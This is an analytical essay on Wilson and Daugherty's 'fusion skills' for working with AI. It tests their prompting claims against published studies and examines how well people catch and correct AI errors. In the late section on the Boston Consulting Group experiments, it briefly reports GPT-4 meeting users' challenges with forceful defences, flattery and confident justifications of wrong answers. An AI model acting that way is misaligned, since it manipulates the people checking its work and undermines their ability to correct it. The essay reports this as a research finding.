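# Fusion skills: H. James Wilson and Paul Daugherty's account of the abilities people need to work with AI

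## What are fusion skills, and how did eight become three?

Fusion skills are abilities that combine the strengths of people and machines to get better results than either could alone. H. James Wilson and Paul R. Daugherty, two executives at the consulting firm Accenture, described eight of them in their 2018 book *Human + Machine*. Their 2024 Harvard Business Review article, *Embracing Gen AI at Work*, concentrates on three: intelligent interrogation, judgment integration and reciprocal apprenticing. They wrote that most people will need at least one of the three to do well in jobs that involve generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. Others use the phrase for different lists. Mayo Clinic's *Fusion Skills* page, for instance, lists five roles for health workers (understander, explainer, skeptic, collaborator and advocate) and credits them to Cabrera and Ankel.

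Wilson is Accenture's global managing director of technology research and thought leadership. Daugherty founded the firm's AI business, was Accenture's chief technology officer when the 2024 article came out, and is now a senior technology advisor there. Accenture earns money when companies adopt AI and when they train their staff to use it. Fortune (2024) reported that Accenture was buying the online training company Udacity and investing a further $1 billion over three years in LearnVantage, its own training business. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO* that, by October 2026, more than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with the firm within a single fiscal year. Wilson and Daugherty disclose the Udacity purchase where they recommend Udacity's courses, and they donate their royalties from the book to education and retraining in fusion skills.

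### The missing middle

The skills are for what Wilson and Daugherty call the missing middle, the work that people and machines do together. It lies between tasks for people alone (leading, creating, judging and empathizing) and tasks that a company can automate completely. In one half of the missing middle, people manage machines, for example by training a customer-service chatbot to respond with more empathy. In the other half, machines augment people, as when pricing software lets a shop manager see how thousands of products affect one another's sales.

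Wilson and Daugherty call this territory "missing" because they think companies overlook it when they sort jobs into those for people and those for machines. In an essay for Porchlight Books, they warned that a company that merely automates an existing process will get little more than incremental improvement. They think the larger gains come from inventing ways for people and machines to do the work together. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, they predict that AI will change who does what, but that its larger effect will be to complement human abilities rather than replace them.

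Much depends on that forecast, because the picture sorts tasks only as they stand at one moment. As machines improve, a task can move from the shared middle to the machine-only end, and the skill of sharing it then loses its use. Accenture's own hiring suggests that both things happen at once. Fairfield reported that Julie Sweet, the company's chief executive, said AI was helping Accenture do more with fewer hires, and that the company would still add workers in every market in 2027, though more slowly.

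### The eight skills of 2018

The chapter that introduced the skills, previewed on O'Reilly's *Extending Human + Machine Collaboration* page, begins in a power plant. Software alerts a maintenance worker that a turbine rotor is wearing out. When the worker asks for details, the computer replies with six months of operating statistics and a warning that the rotor stands to lose 69 percent of its useful life. The system was typical of AI in a 2018 book, in that it could hold a sort of conversation, but only about the one machine it monitored.

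*Advancing Missing Middle Skills for Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2018 paper that Accenture produced with the Aspen Institute, an American policy organization, gives the eight definitions in their handiest form. Daugherty is one of its four authors. Wilson is not an author, but the paper cites the book as the work of both men and thanks him in the acknowledgments. Several of the definitions refer to AI agents. Today the term means AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as search engines or company databases, with limited human direction. In 2018 Accenture's writers used it more loosely, for scheduling assistants and office chatbots among other things.

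| Skill | Definition in 2018 | Place in the missing middle |
|---|---|---|
| Re-humanizing time | Making more time for distinctly human work, such as dealing with people, creating and deciding | People manage machines |
| Responsible normalizing | Responsibly shaping the purpose of human–machine interaction, and how individuals, businesses and society see it | People manage machines |
| Judgment integration | Deciding on a course of action when a machine is uncertain what to do | People manage machines |
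| Intelligent interrogation | Knowing how best to question an AI system, in general terms or in detail, to get the insight one needs | Machines augment people |
| Bot-based empowerment | Working well with AI agents to extend one's own capabilities, in a business process or a career | Machines augment people |
| Holistic melding | Forming sound mental models of AI agents so that a process turns out better | Machines augment people |
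| Reciprocal apprenticing | Working alongside AI agents so that they learn new skills, while people learn on the job to work in AI-enhanced processes | Both |
| Relentless reimagining | Creating new processes and business models from scratch instead of automating old ones | Both |

(The paper's appendix prints "Humans manage machines" above the second group of three as well as the first. The matrix earlier in the same paper has the correct label.)

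Some of these skills are hard to picture from a definition, but an article in the Ivey Business Journal, which presents the same eight as findings of Accenture's research, gives examples. Its hypothetical examples for responsible normalizing are a driverless car injuring a child and truck drivers going on strike against self-driving trucks. Either event could destroy public confidence in the technology as a whole. Chief executives therefore need to learn what worries the communities that AI affects and do something about it, and workers may become allies if they have some say in the matter. The article lists requirements for this skill ranging from the humanities to public relations, which points to an ambiguity in its aim. The aim could be to reduce the harm that AI does to a community or to get the community to accept AI, and a company could do the second without the first.

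Stitch Fix is a happier example of relentless reimagining. The article describes it as a clothing company with no online store to browse. Customers filled out a style survey and sent in measurements, notes and collections of pictures they liked. Algorithms analyzed this material, and a human stylist used the results to choose five items. Customers kept what suited them and returned the rest. If a retailer had only automated its old process, it would presumably have just improved its search tool.

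The Accenture and Aspen paper contains no test of whether people with these eight skills get better results from a machine than people without them. The researchers interviewed nearly 40 executives and specialists between January and August 2018. They also analyzed the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and found that, between 2004 and 2016, creativity had become more important in more than half of American jobs, complex reasoning in over 45 percent, and social and emotional skills in 35 percent. Those are broad human abilities, and the data end before most workers had used anything they would call AI. The researchers then classified the fusion skills by breaking each one down into aptitudes and matching these to ten "intelligences" from the psychological literature, such as practical, moral and interpersonal intelligence.

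### The three skills of 2024

ChatGPT and its rivals appeared between the book and the article. They run on large language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. A prompt is the instructions and other material that a user gives the model. It can be a one-line question, or it can include pages of company documents, worked examples and directions for approaching a problem.

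Wilson and Daugherty begin their case for the three skills with a change in who can use AI. Putting it to work once required code, which left it to technologists, but now anyone can do so with commands in everyday language. They make this point most directly about reciprocal apprenticing, which they say only data scientists and analytics experts used to need and which has become crucial in nontechnical jobs. They estimate that companies could use generative AI to augment, automate or reinvent more than 40 percent of all US work activity. They add that most employees improvise their instructions to these models and get unreliable results, especially on tasks that require complex reasoning.

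All three names come from the 2018 list, but their meanings have changed. The Ivey Business Journal illustrated intelligent interrogation with Steve Schnur, who ran retail operations at a resort and used pricing software fed with weekly sales reports on about 7,000 items. Schnur would ask what happens to sales of Tylenol if the price of Advil goes up. He had to know the business well enough to ask useful questions, but he did not need to consider how the software worked out its answers. In 2024 intelligent interrogation means instructing a language model in ways that produce "measurably better reasoning and outcomes", which includes telling it how to reason through the problem. This claim is stronger than the old one and easier to test, because a researcher can give a model the same problem with and without the recommended instructions.

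Judgment integration has also broadened. In 2018 it covered cases where a machine could not determine what to do. Shell's Sensabot, a robot that inspected equipment at a remote site in Kazakhstan, had a human operator who watched the video feed, weighed the risks and settled anything ambiguous. The 2024 version keeps this case and adds a second, in which the model lacks the business or ethical context that its reasoning needs. This makes the skill much harder, because a model that lacks context may answer as fluently as ever, so the person has to notice the gap unaided. Wilson and Daugherty acknowledge this when they write that the skill requires sensing where, when and how to step in. They propose to measure it by the reliability, accuracy and explainability of the AI's output.

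In reciprocal apprenticing, the method of teaching has changed. In the 2018 version, each worker was meant to be a "role model" for digital colleagues, which would learn the job by working beside a person. By 2024, workers put company data and organizational knowledge into prompts, and learn how to get the model to handle more sophisticated work as they do so. The idea that people and AI teach each other remains, though what a language model can be said to learn from a prompt is a separate question.

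### What the shorter list leaves out

Wilson and Daugherty do not explain why the 2024 article leaves out five of the skills, and the article never mentions that there were once eight. The expanded edition of their book, which Harvard Business Review Press published the same month, September 2024, adds a chapter on generative AI and keeps all eight. Morris's *Human + Machine*, a review of that edition, lists "Eight New Fusion Skills for an AI Workplace" at pages 239 to 260. Accenture's *Human + Machine Videobook* (2025) also promises eight. The shorter list is therefore best read as a selection for one magazine article about language models, and citing "the three fusion skills" as Wilson and Daugherty's settled view overstates their position.

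Of the three 2024 skills, one comes from the managing side of the missing middle, one from the augmented side, and one from the pair that spans both. An employee can practice all three alone, in conversation with a model, without anyone's permission beyond access to the software. Many of the omitted skills depend on other people. For re-humanizing time, the Ivey Business Journal article suggests that AI which reads X-rays and searches medical records could give physicians more minutes with patients, and that physicians must then be able to shift quickly to patient care. But the clinic usually decides whether those minutes go to patients or to more appointments. Bot-based empowerment and holistic melding are exceptions, since a person can work on either alone. The article's examples of the first include scheduling assistants and tools that improve one's writing. Holistic melding has no heading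 in 2024, although it is hard to see how someone could sense when to step in without some mental model of how the machine tends to fail.

Responsible normalizing is the most serious omission. Wilson and Daugherty do address ethics in the 2024 article. They tell readers to keep confidential data out of public models and to watch for bias in their own prompts, and they hope AI output will have a positive influence on society. But all of this concerns one user's conduct and the quality of one piece of output. The 2018 skill was about people who may never touch the system, such as the truck driver whose job it threatens or the family on the street where it is driving, and whether they have any say. Someone could master all three remaining skills without ever having to consider these people.

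The loss of relentless reimagining matters because that skill meant asking whether a process should exist in its current form, whereas the three skills help a worker get more out of AI within a process that somebody else has designed. Sharma, Guan and Wilson (2026) return to the subject in *Design Processes to Evolve with Emerging Technology*, though they use neither that name nor the phrase "fusion skills". They urge companies to redesign their processes from scratch, test the new designs on a digital twin (a detailed computer simulation of the operation) and then hand much of the execution to AI agents. The agents coordinate whole workflows and manage the handoffs between systems and people. The employees who remain become "process stewards", who keep the agents' work in line with the company's ethical standards, legal obligations and strategy. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 senior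 executives, they found that 20 percent said their organizations were redesigning processes with AI at the core, while 29 percent were improving existing processes step by step.

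## Does skill in instructing and teaching AI still improve its work?

The pricing software that Steve Schnur used at the resort in 2018 identified Advil and Tylenol only by stock number. According to the Ivey Business Journal, it could show him that Tylenol had sold better the last time Advil went up by 25 cents, but a person had to know that both are painkillers to think of asking. How he phrased the question presumably mattered little. With a language model, rewording a question can improve or worsen the reasoning, and in 2024 Wilson and Daugherty offered techniques for improving it. Most of their evidence came from models of 2022 and 2023.

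### Directing the model's reasoning

Wilson and Daugherty begin with chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. They suggest adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text already there, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. This helps most when a problem is too long to solve in one step.

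Their example asks how much remains of a department's $500,000 budget after it has spent 20 percent on equipment, allocated 30 percent for a new hire and received another $50,000. The model's answer takes both percentages from the original budget: $500,000 − $100,000 − $150,000 + $50,000 = $300,000. But the 30 percent could also apply to the $400,000 left after the equipment, in which case the new hire costs $120,000 and the answer is $330,000. The written steps can't establish which the department meant. They do let the user see which reading the model used (if they reflect how it got there, which is a separate problem), while "$300,000" alone would not. A user can remove the ambiguity without any special phrase by writing "30 percent of the original budget".

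Wilson and Daugherty write that the step-by-step sentence can make output more than three times as accurate, on tasks "from math to strategic reasoning". Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, had tried the sentence on twelve sets of problems, mainly with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. They compared its answers with those of the same model without the sentence. Seven of the twelve show how much the effect varied:

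| Test | What the model had to do | Correct without the sentence | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Solve arithmetic word problems with several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | Solve harder math word problems with several steps | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Coin Flip | Say whether a coin still shows heads after four people flip it or leave it alone | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| StrategyQA | Answer questions whose intermediate steps are unstated | 12.7% | 54.8% |
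| SVAMP | Solve arithmetic word problems | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| AddSub | Solve easy arithmetic problems | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions that call on everyday knowledge | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Accuracy more than tripled on five of the twelve sets and fell slightly on a few. The "strategic reasoning" is probably StrategyQA, a set of questions unrelated to business strategy, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The gain on StrategyQA depended on how the researchers asked for the final answer. With the plainer wording "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without the step-by-step sentence and 52.3 percent with it. Kojima and colleagues reported no gain on commonsense questions.

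For work that needs expertise, Wilson and Daugherty recommend training a model in stages. They cite an experiment from Ross and Gopinath's *Chaining thoughts and LLMs to learn DNA structural biophysics* (2024), which tested how well GPT-3.5 Turbo could predict which bases pair up when two strands of DNA meet. A model that gave the structure straight away was right 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for a model that worked along the strands base by base. Accuracy rose to 92.8 percent when a separate model first converted one strand into its reverse complement, the sequence that would bind to it perfectly.

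That is good evidence for dividing up a hard task, but Ross and Gopinath got it by fine-tuning a model on 10,000 worked examples, not by prompting. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They could produce so many examples because an existing program, NUPACK, calculates the structures. Wilson and Daugherty mention the fine-tuning, then apply the idea to inventory management, where managers would train, test and validate a model on each subtask, from demand forecasting to reordering. Few managers have 10,000 correct demand forecasts to train on, and an employee typing into a chat window is not training the model in this way.

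For open-ended work, Wilson and Daugherty advise guiding the model toward several possible paths to a solution. They cite an experiment in which, by their account, GPT-4 assistants with detailed "superforecaster" prompts made predictions 43 percent more accurate than those of models without such prompts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead measured the predictions of 991 people, who could consult an assistant while they forecast six quantities, such as the closing value of a stock index. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with a long prompt on good forecasting practice. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, instructed not to forecast. The control model therefore made no predictions to compare with, and the groups differed in model as well as prompt.

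The 43 percent figure is also the less reliable of two results. In their planned analysis, the researchers found that people with GPT-4 Turbo were 23 percent more accurate than the control group. They got 43 percent in an exploratory analysis, after dropping a question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, that had strongly affected the result.

A third group in the same experiment also used GPT-4 Turbo, but with a prompt telling it to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Across all six questions, the researchers found no significant difference between this group and the one with the good prompt. Without the Bitcoin question, the group with the good prompt improved on the control group by 43 percent, and the group with the bad prompt by 28 percent. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using the stronger model,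 not from the prompt.

Schoenegger and Tetlock, who worked on that experiment, later tested prompts on models alone with other researchers. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about future events, using a plain control prompt and 37 alternatives. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

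No prompt produced a statistically significant improvement. The step-by-step instruction lowered the score by 0.011 and a short superforecaster persona by 0.001. Two prompts made the forecasts significantly worse, by about 0.03 each. One was an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal method of updating a probability as evidence comes in. The other was called Propose-Evaluate-Select, which sounds similar to exploring several paths. The researchers then tested combined prompts and added o1 and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem before answering. Again, no prompt gave a robust improvement.

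### Teaching by example

Reciprocal apprenticing relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Wilson and Daugherty recommend giving the model "thought demonstrations", examples of how to approach a problem. In the least-to-most version, the examples show the model how to break a problem into simpler ones, solve the easiest first and use each answer to solve the next. They report that this raises accuracy from 16 percent to 99 percent, but do not name the task.

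The task was SCAN, a test in which a model translates short commands into sequences of actions. "Look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, 14 examples of such translations and 8 examples of how to split a long command into short ones. It got 99.7 percent right on commands that needed longer sequences. This was a real achievement, since the specialized systems that could solve SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples. The 16 percent was the same model's score with chain-of-thought prompting, which Wilson and Daugherty recommend a few paragraphs earlier. On the math problems of GSM8K, however, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy only from 60.9 to 62.4 percent. It helped more on problems with at least five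 steps (from 39.1 to 45.2 percent) and slightly lowered accuracy on those with two.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to math problems often lacking the obvious breakdown that SCAN commands have. They warn that examples of breaking down math problems will not teach a model to break down commonsense questions, so each kind of problem needs a new prompt. They also found that the model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem once someone gave it the right breakdown, and they remark that a person who can break a problem down has essentially solved it.

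This helps interpret Wilson and Daugherty's own example, in which a marketing manager plans a new line of fitnesswear. The manager tells the model to identify the audience, write messages for it, choose channels for the messages, and then divide the budget among the channels. The manager has used knowledge of how marketing works to break the task into these steps. In that respect, the math results support putting expertise in the prompt. But a marketing plan has no answer key, and there is no reason to expect anything like a jump from 16 to 99 percent.

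Wilson and Daugherty's other evidence for teaching by example is a medical study. Researchers put examples of radiology reports, patient questions, progress notes and doctor–patient dialogues into prompts, and 81 percent of the models' summaries were then equivalent or superior to summaries by people. (Wilson and Daugherty credit Nature, but the paper, by Van Veen and colleagues, appeared in Nature Medicine.) The 81 percent figure includes ties, and it doesn't show how much the examples helped, because it compares models with people. Measuring that would require comparing the summaries with those the same model writes without examples.

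### What the model keeps

Wilson and Daugherty also describe a sales leader who trains a model by supplying company data. The leader first provides past sales and asks about next quarter's demand, then adds customers' budgets and software upgrades, and then marketing statistics. They write that the model's answers improve as it "accumulates more experience" with the firm's sales process.

This is a fair description of what happens within one conversation. The earlier material stays in the prompt, up to a length limit, and can inform the next answer. But the model's parameters have not changed. When the sales leader starts a new conversation, the model has no more information about the firm than on the first day, unless the software adds saved material from earlier conversations to the prompt or the company has fine-tuned the model. Many AI products now save such material as memories or instruction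 files, which makes the description more accurate than it was in 2024. Somebody then has to maintain the saved material, and a wrong assumption about last year's customers will persist in it.

*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested whether coding agents do better with "skills", guidance drawn from records of developers' past sessions and saved for later tasks. Agents scored highest, at 68.4, with a single generic skill drawn from all the developers' sessions, about three points more than with no skill. Scores with a developer's own skill did not differ significantly from scores with the generic skill or with that of another developer picked at random. The value of a developer's own skill also depended on which model wrote it and which agent used it. So there is little evidence that an agent benefits from learning how one person works. Giving an agent a company's sales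 figures may still help, since no generic file contains them.

Accenture has since described a more ambitious form of apprenticing, called co-learning. *Learning, Reinvented* (Close, Durg and colleagues, 2025), which neither Wilson nor Daugherty co-wrote, defines it as a continuous cycle in which people teach technology and learn from it at the same time. In the paper's call-center example, an AI agent listens to a call, transcribes it and suggests replies. If the representative edits, skips or rates a suggestion, the system uses this feedback to retrain its guidance for future calls. After the call, the representative gets a 30-second recap of what worked.

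This would fix the weakness in the sales example, because the correction would outlast the conversation. It would be harder to do well than it sounds, because the system has to tell whether a representative skipped a suggestion because it was wrong or because the caller was in a hurry. Close and colleagues acknowledge that fully fledged co-learning "remains aspirational". In one of their real cases, a cloud company had to certify more than 15,000 employees on a sales pitch within a month. It used an AI coaching tool, and participants covered more than twice as many key points in their last practice session as in their first. The people learned in that case, and Close and colleagues ask readers to imagine a later version of the tool that would learn each representative's style.

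It is also uncertain whether people learn much when the AI does the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied 54 computer science students who each built a website with one of two AI tools. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot and had to write the code themselves or adapt generic snippets. Students with the agent produced more accurate websites at first but understood their code less well, and they did no better than the others when extending the site. They still preferred the agent. An employee who hands more and more work to an agent may get better at delegating but worse at the work itself, which is not what Wilson and Daugherty mean by an apprenticeship.

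### Prompting newer models

Reasoning models now work through steps without being asked, whether or not they show them, and even ordinary models have improved so much that the old prompting tricks help less. *chain-of-thought in large language models*, a post on bythyag's personal blog, describes a small replication with versions of GPT-4 and with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models scored between 93 and 96 percent on GSM8K and a commonsense test, with or without chain-of-thought prompts. A model that is already right 95 percent of the time has little room to improve, so the replication doesn't show whether the prompts help on harder problems. Still, the step-by-step sentence had once raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10 to 41 percent.

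The Wharton School's Generative AI Labs published the series *Prompting Science* in 2025, including a report on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompts. The labs also tested the common advice to give a model an expert persona, such as "act like a world-class Python developer", by asking six models graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. The personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes made the answers worse, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication.

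A better model still lacks information the user hasn't given it. In the budget example, a model can't determine by reasoning alone whether the 30 percent refers to the original $500,000 or to what was left, although a good model may ask or state its assumption. Supplying such details is a part of intelligent interrogation close to what Schnur was doing in 2018, and it seems likely to remain useful longer than any particular prompt phrase.

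Correct and relevant help can also fail. In *The Value of a Prompt* (2026), researchers gave a model the correct first step of the solution to each of twelve problems and estimated how much easier this made it to reach the answer. The benefit was consistently positive for only six. Leaving the model's own thinking out of the estimate could reverse the conclusion about whether a prompt helped. A manager who carefully explains how to begin may therefore help or hinder the model, and it is hard to know which without trying the task both with and without the explanation.

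People differ in how well they write instructions. *Prompt Coach* (2026) scored prompts by professional software developers on eight aspects of quality. The scores averaged 63 and had almost no relation to years of programming experience (a correlation of 0.11), which supports Wilson and Daugherty's view that instructing a model is a skill of its own. The developers' scores rose after they practiced with an AI tutor. But a language model did the scoring, with the same setup that the tutor used to evaluate prompts, so the developers may partly have learned what that model rates highly. The scores also rate the prompts rather than the resulting code, and a better prompt is only useful if it leads to better code.

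With coding agents, a setting can matter more than an extra tool. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), an observational study, attributes first-try reliability to reasoning effort, a setting for how much thinking a model does, rather than to a browser that let the agent inspect the interface it was building. The researchers ran identical configurations repeatedly because results vary from run to run.

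That variation is a problem for Wilson and Daugherty's advice that users learn by adding context, adjusting the wording and experimenting until they get the results they want. Someone who stops at the first good answer may credit the new wording for a lucky result, then teach the phrase to colleagues. Running the old and new prompts several times each on a task with a known answer would be a fairer test.

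## Can people tell when to overrule an AI system?

Most work has no known answer to test a prompt against, so somebody has to judge what the model produces. Wilson and Daugherty call this judgment integration. In practice, a person has to notice that something may be wrong, decide whether to step in, and correct the output without making it worse.

### Noticing a problem

The Ivey Business Journal described Shell's Sensabot as the first robot of its kind approved for potentially dangerous oil and gas sites. It was fairly easy to notice when human judgment was needed, because a remote operator was already watching and controlling the robot. If a dark patch appeared under a pipe, for example, the operator could stop, look again and decide whether it was oil or a shadow.

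When a machine is uncertain, as the 2018 definition assumed, software can pass the case to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Low confidence was a useful warning, since the model was wrong on 76 of them. But even with these doubtful cases picked out for them, people who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 61 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 77 percent when it was right. Seeing the answers made people significantly more accurate only on the questions the model had right.

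Missing context, which Wilson and Daugherty added in 2024, may produce no warning. Suppose a model drafts a letter refusing a refund. The letter follows the company's written policy, but a manager promised this customer an exception by phone, and the model has no information about the call. The model's confidence would be high, and the letter would look fine. Only someone who knows about the call can catch the mistake, and only if they remember it when they see the letter. A confident factual error similarly gives the reader no sign that the output needs checking.

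People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. A real product would presumably make fewer errors, but its users would then have less reason to stay alert.

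### Correcting the output

Wilson and Daugherty's first technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt when it answers. They recommend it for tasks that need reliable and current information. A pharmaceutical researcher, for example, might draw on genome databases, recent journal articles and guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration. Wilson and Daugherty mistakenly describe RAG as adding this information to the model's "training sources", but RAG doesn't change the model's parameters.

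A RAG system can show which passages it retrieved, so the researcher checking an answer can open them and see whether they support what the model wrote. Nobody can do that with what the model learned in training. But if the search misses the relevant guideline, the model may answer just as fluently without it. RAG also can't retrieve what nobody wrote down, such as the manager's promise on the phone.

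Wilson and Daugherty advise putting confidential material only into company-approved models behind the corporate firewall. Where company policy allows, they also accept services whose terms rule out keeping the data for training. They exclude open-source models altogether, which seems too broad, because a company can run one on its own servers. On bias, they describe a financial analyst who asks a model to explain how yesterday's quarterly report signals five years of growth. They call this recency bias, the tendency to give recent information too much weight. The prompt also assumes that the report supports the forecast. The analyst could ask whether it does and what counts against it. These habits are sensible ways to prevent problems, but they do little to help anyone find an error in finished work.

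When a model's output looks wrong, Wilson and Daugherty advise users to find the faulty step instead of telling the model to try again. The user then has a second model work through that step alone and gives the result to the first model. In their example, a scientist developing a polymer with ChatGPT finds an error in one step of a chain of calculations and asks Claude to break that step into smaller problems.

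The method comes from Ahn and Shin's *Recursive Chain-of-Feedback Prevents Performance Degradation from Redundant Prompting* (2024). They tried it on 50 math questions that ChatGPT-3.5 had failed. One round corrected 31, and a second corrected 6 more. They call these results preliminary, and they did not test whether giving the second model the whole question would have worked as well. Their evidence that repeated prompting makes answers worse is weaker, because some of the decline may come from the scoring rule. They scored each answer by its distance from the correct number and added a growing penalty when the model "gave up", which included repeating the same wrong answer three times.

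Ahn and Shin also knew from the start which answers were wrong, and their method requires a person to identify the faulty step by hand. The polymer scientist doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so she has to do the hardest part, finding the error, before she can use the method.

A second model might help people find an AI system's mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial reviewing tools check the papers. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the benefit came from using different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is discouraging for judgment integration, because missing context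 is an omission too. Someone would also have to go through GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

False alarms matter because a reviewer can spoil correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. Imagine a reviewer who fixes 60 percent of an AI system's errors and wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct answers. Over 1,000 outputs, the result depends on how good the system was to begin with:

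| Accuracy before review | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 30 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 93.25% |

In general, if the system's accuracy is *a*, the share of errors fixed is *d* and the share of correct answers spoiled is *f*, accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*. Review raises accuracy only while *a* is below *d*/(*d* + *f*), which for this reviewer is about 92.3 percent. The reviewer who was useful last year can do harm this year without getting any worse, simply because the AI has improved. (The calculation treats all errors as equally costly. If a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm wastes ten minutes, review may be worthwhile well above that point.)

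Real reviewers may do worse than the imaginary one. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. The reviewers caught 44 percent of 26 planted errors and objected to 10 percent of correct scores. If every catch led to a correct answer and every false alarm to a wrong one, these rates would lower a system's accuracy from 90 percent to 85.4 percent. The study is small, and reviewers can object to a score without replacing it. Where the researchers had left the AI's scores unaltered, its feedback brought the reviewers' ratings closer to the reference ratings, although the AI's comments had also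 helped to set those reference ratings.

In experiments on people working with AI, performance also depends on who is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better.

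Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments in which the AI was 73 percent accurate on two tasks. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the AI. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55 percent on their own and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, judgment integration depends heavily on knowing the subject, and a general course in working with AI may not teach that.

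Most of those systems were not generative. An update by the same researchers in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also measured the AI alone, however, they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks, so the exact figures need some caution. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments. It is tentative evidence that a person may add more by taking over part of a task than by approving the AI's work on all of it.

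A field experiment with 244 junior staff at Boston Consulting Group shows in more detail how people intervene. Randazzo and colleagues reported it in *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a December 2025 working paper. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarizes the paper in *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*. Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI* that the consultants read interview notes and business data about a fictional company, chose one of its three brands for investment and wrote a memo to its chief executive. They could use a tool built on GPT-4 however they liked.

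About 60 percent of the consultants worked with the AI throughout, going back and forth over its suggestions. Another 27 percent handed it nearly the whole task, and 44 percent of this group accepted its output without changes. The other 14 percent kept control of the analysis and used the AI for particular jobs. One of them asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. This group recommended the correct brand most often. But the consultants chose their own ways of working, so the better analysts may have preferred to do the analysis themselves.

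Asking the AI to check its own work was risky. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) report in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* that consultants who did so were sometimes convinced by confident justifications of wrong answers. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a related study of 72 consultants in which GPT-4's responses to challenges became more forceful defences of its conclusions, with more statistics, then apologies and flattery. Newer models may respond differently, but the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is sound either way.

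A more drastic remedy is to keep the AI's answer from the reviewer at first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people AI advice with having a person and an AI answer separately, then asking a second person to settle any disagreement. If all three are right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the second method gives the right answer 89.6 percent of the time, and nobody has to judge whether the AI sounds convincing. But if the AI is right 95 percent of the time, adding the same two people lowers accuracy slightly, to 94.4 percent. The method also requires doing the work twice. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI grader began by grading the tests themselves, which may be good checking but saves no time.

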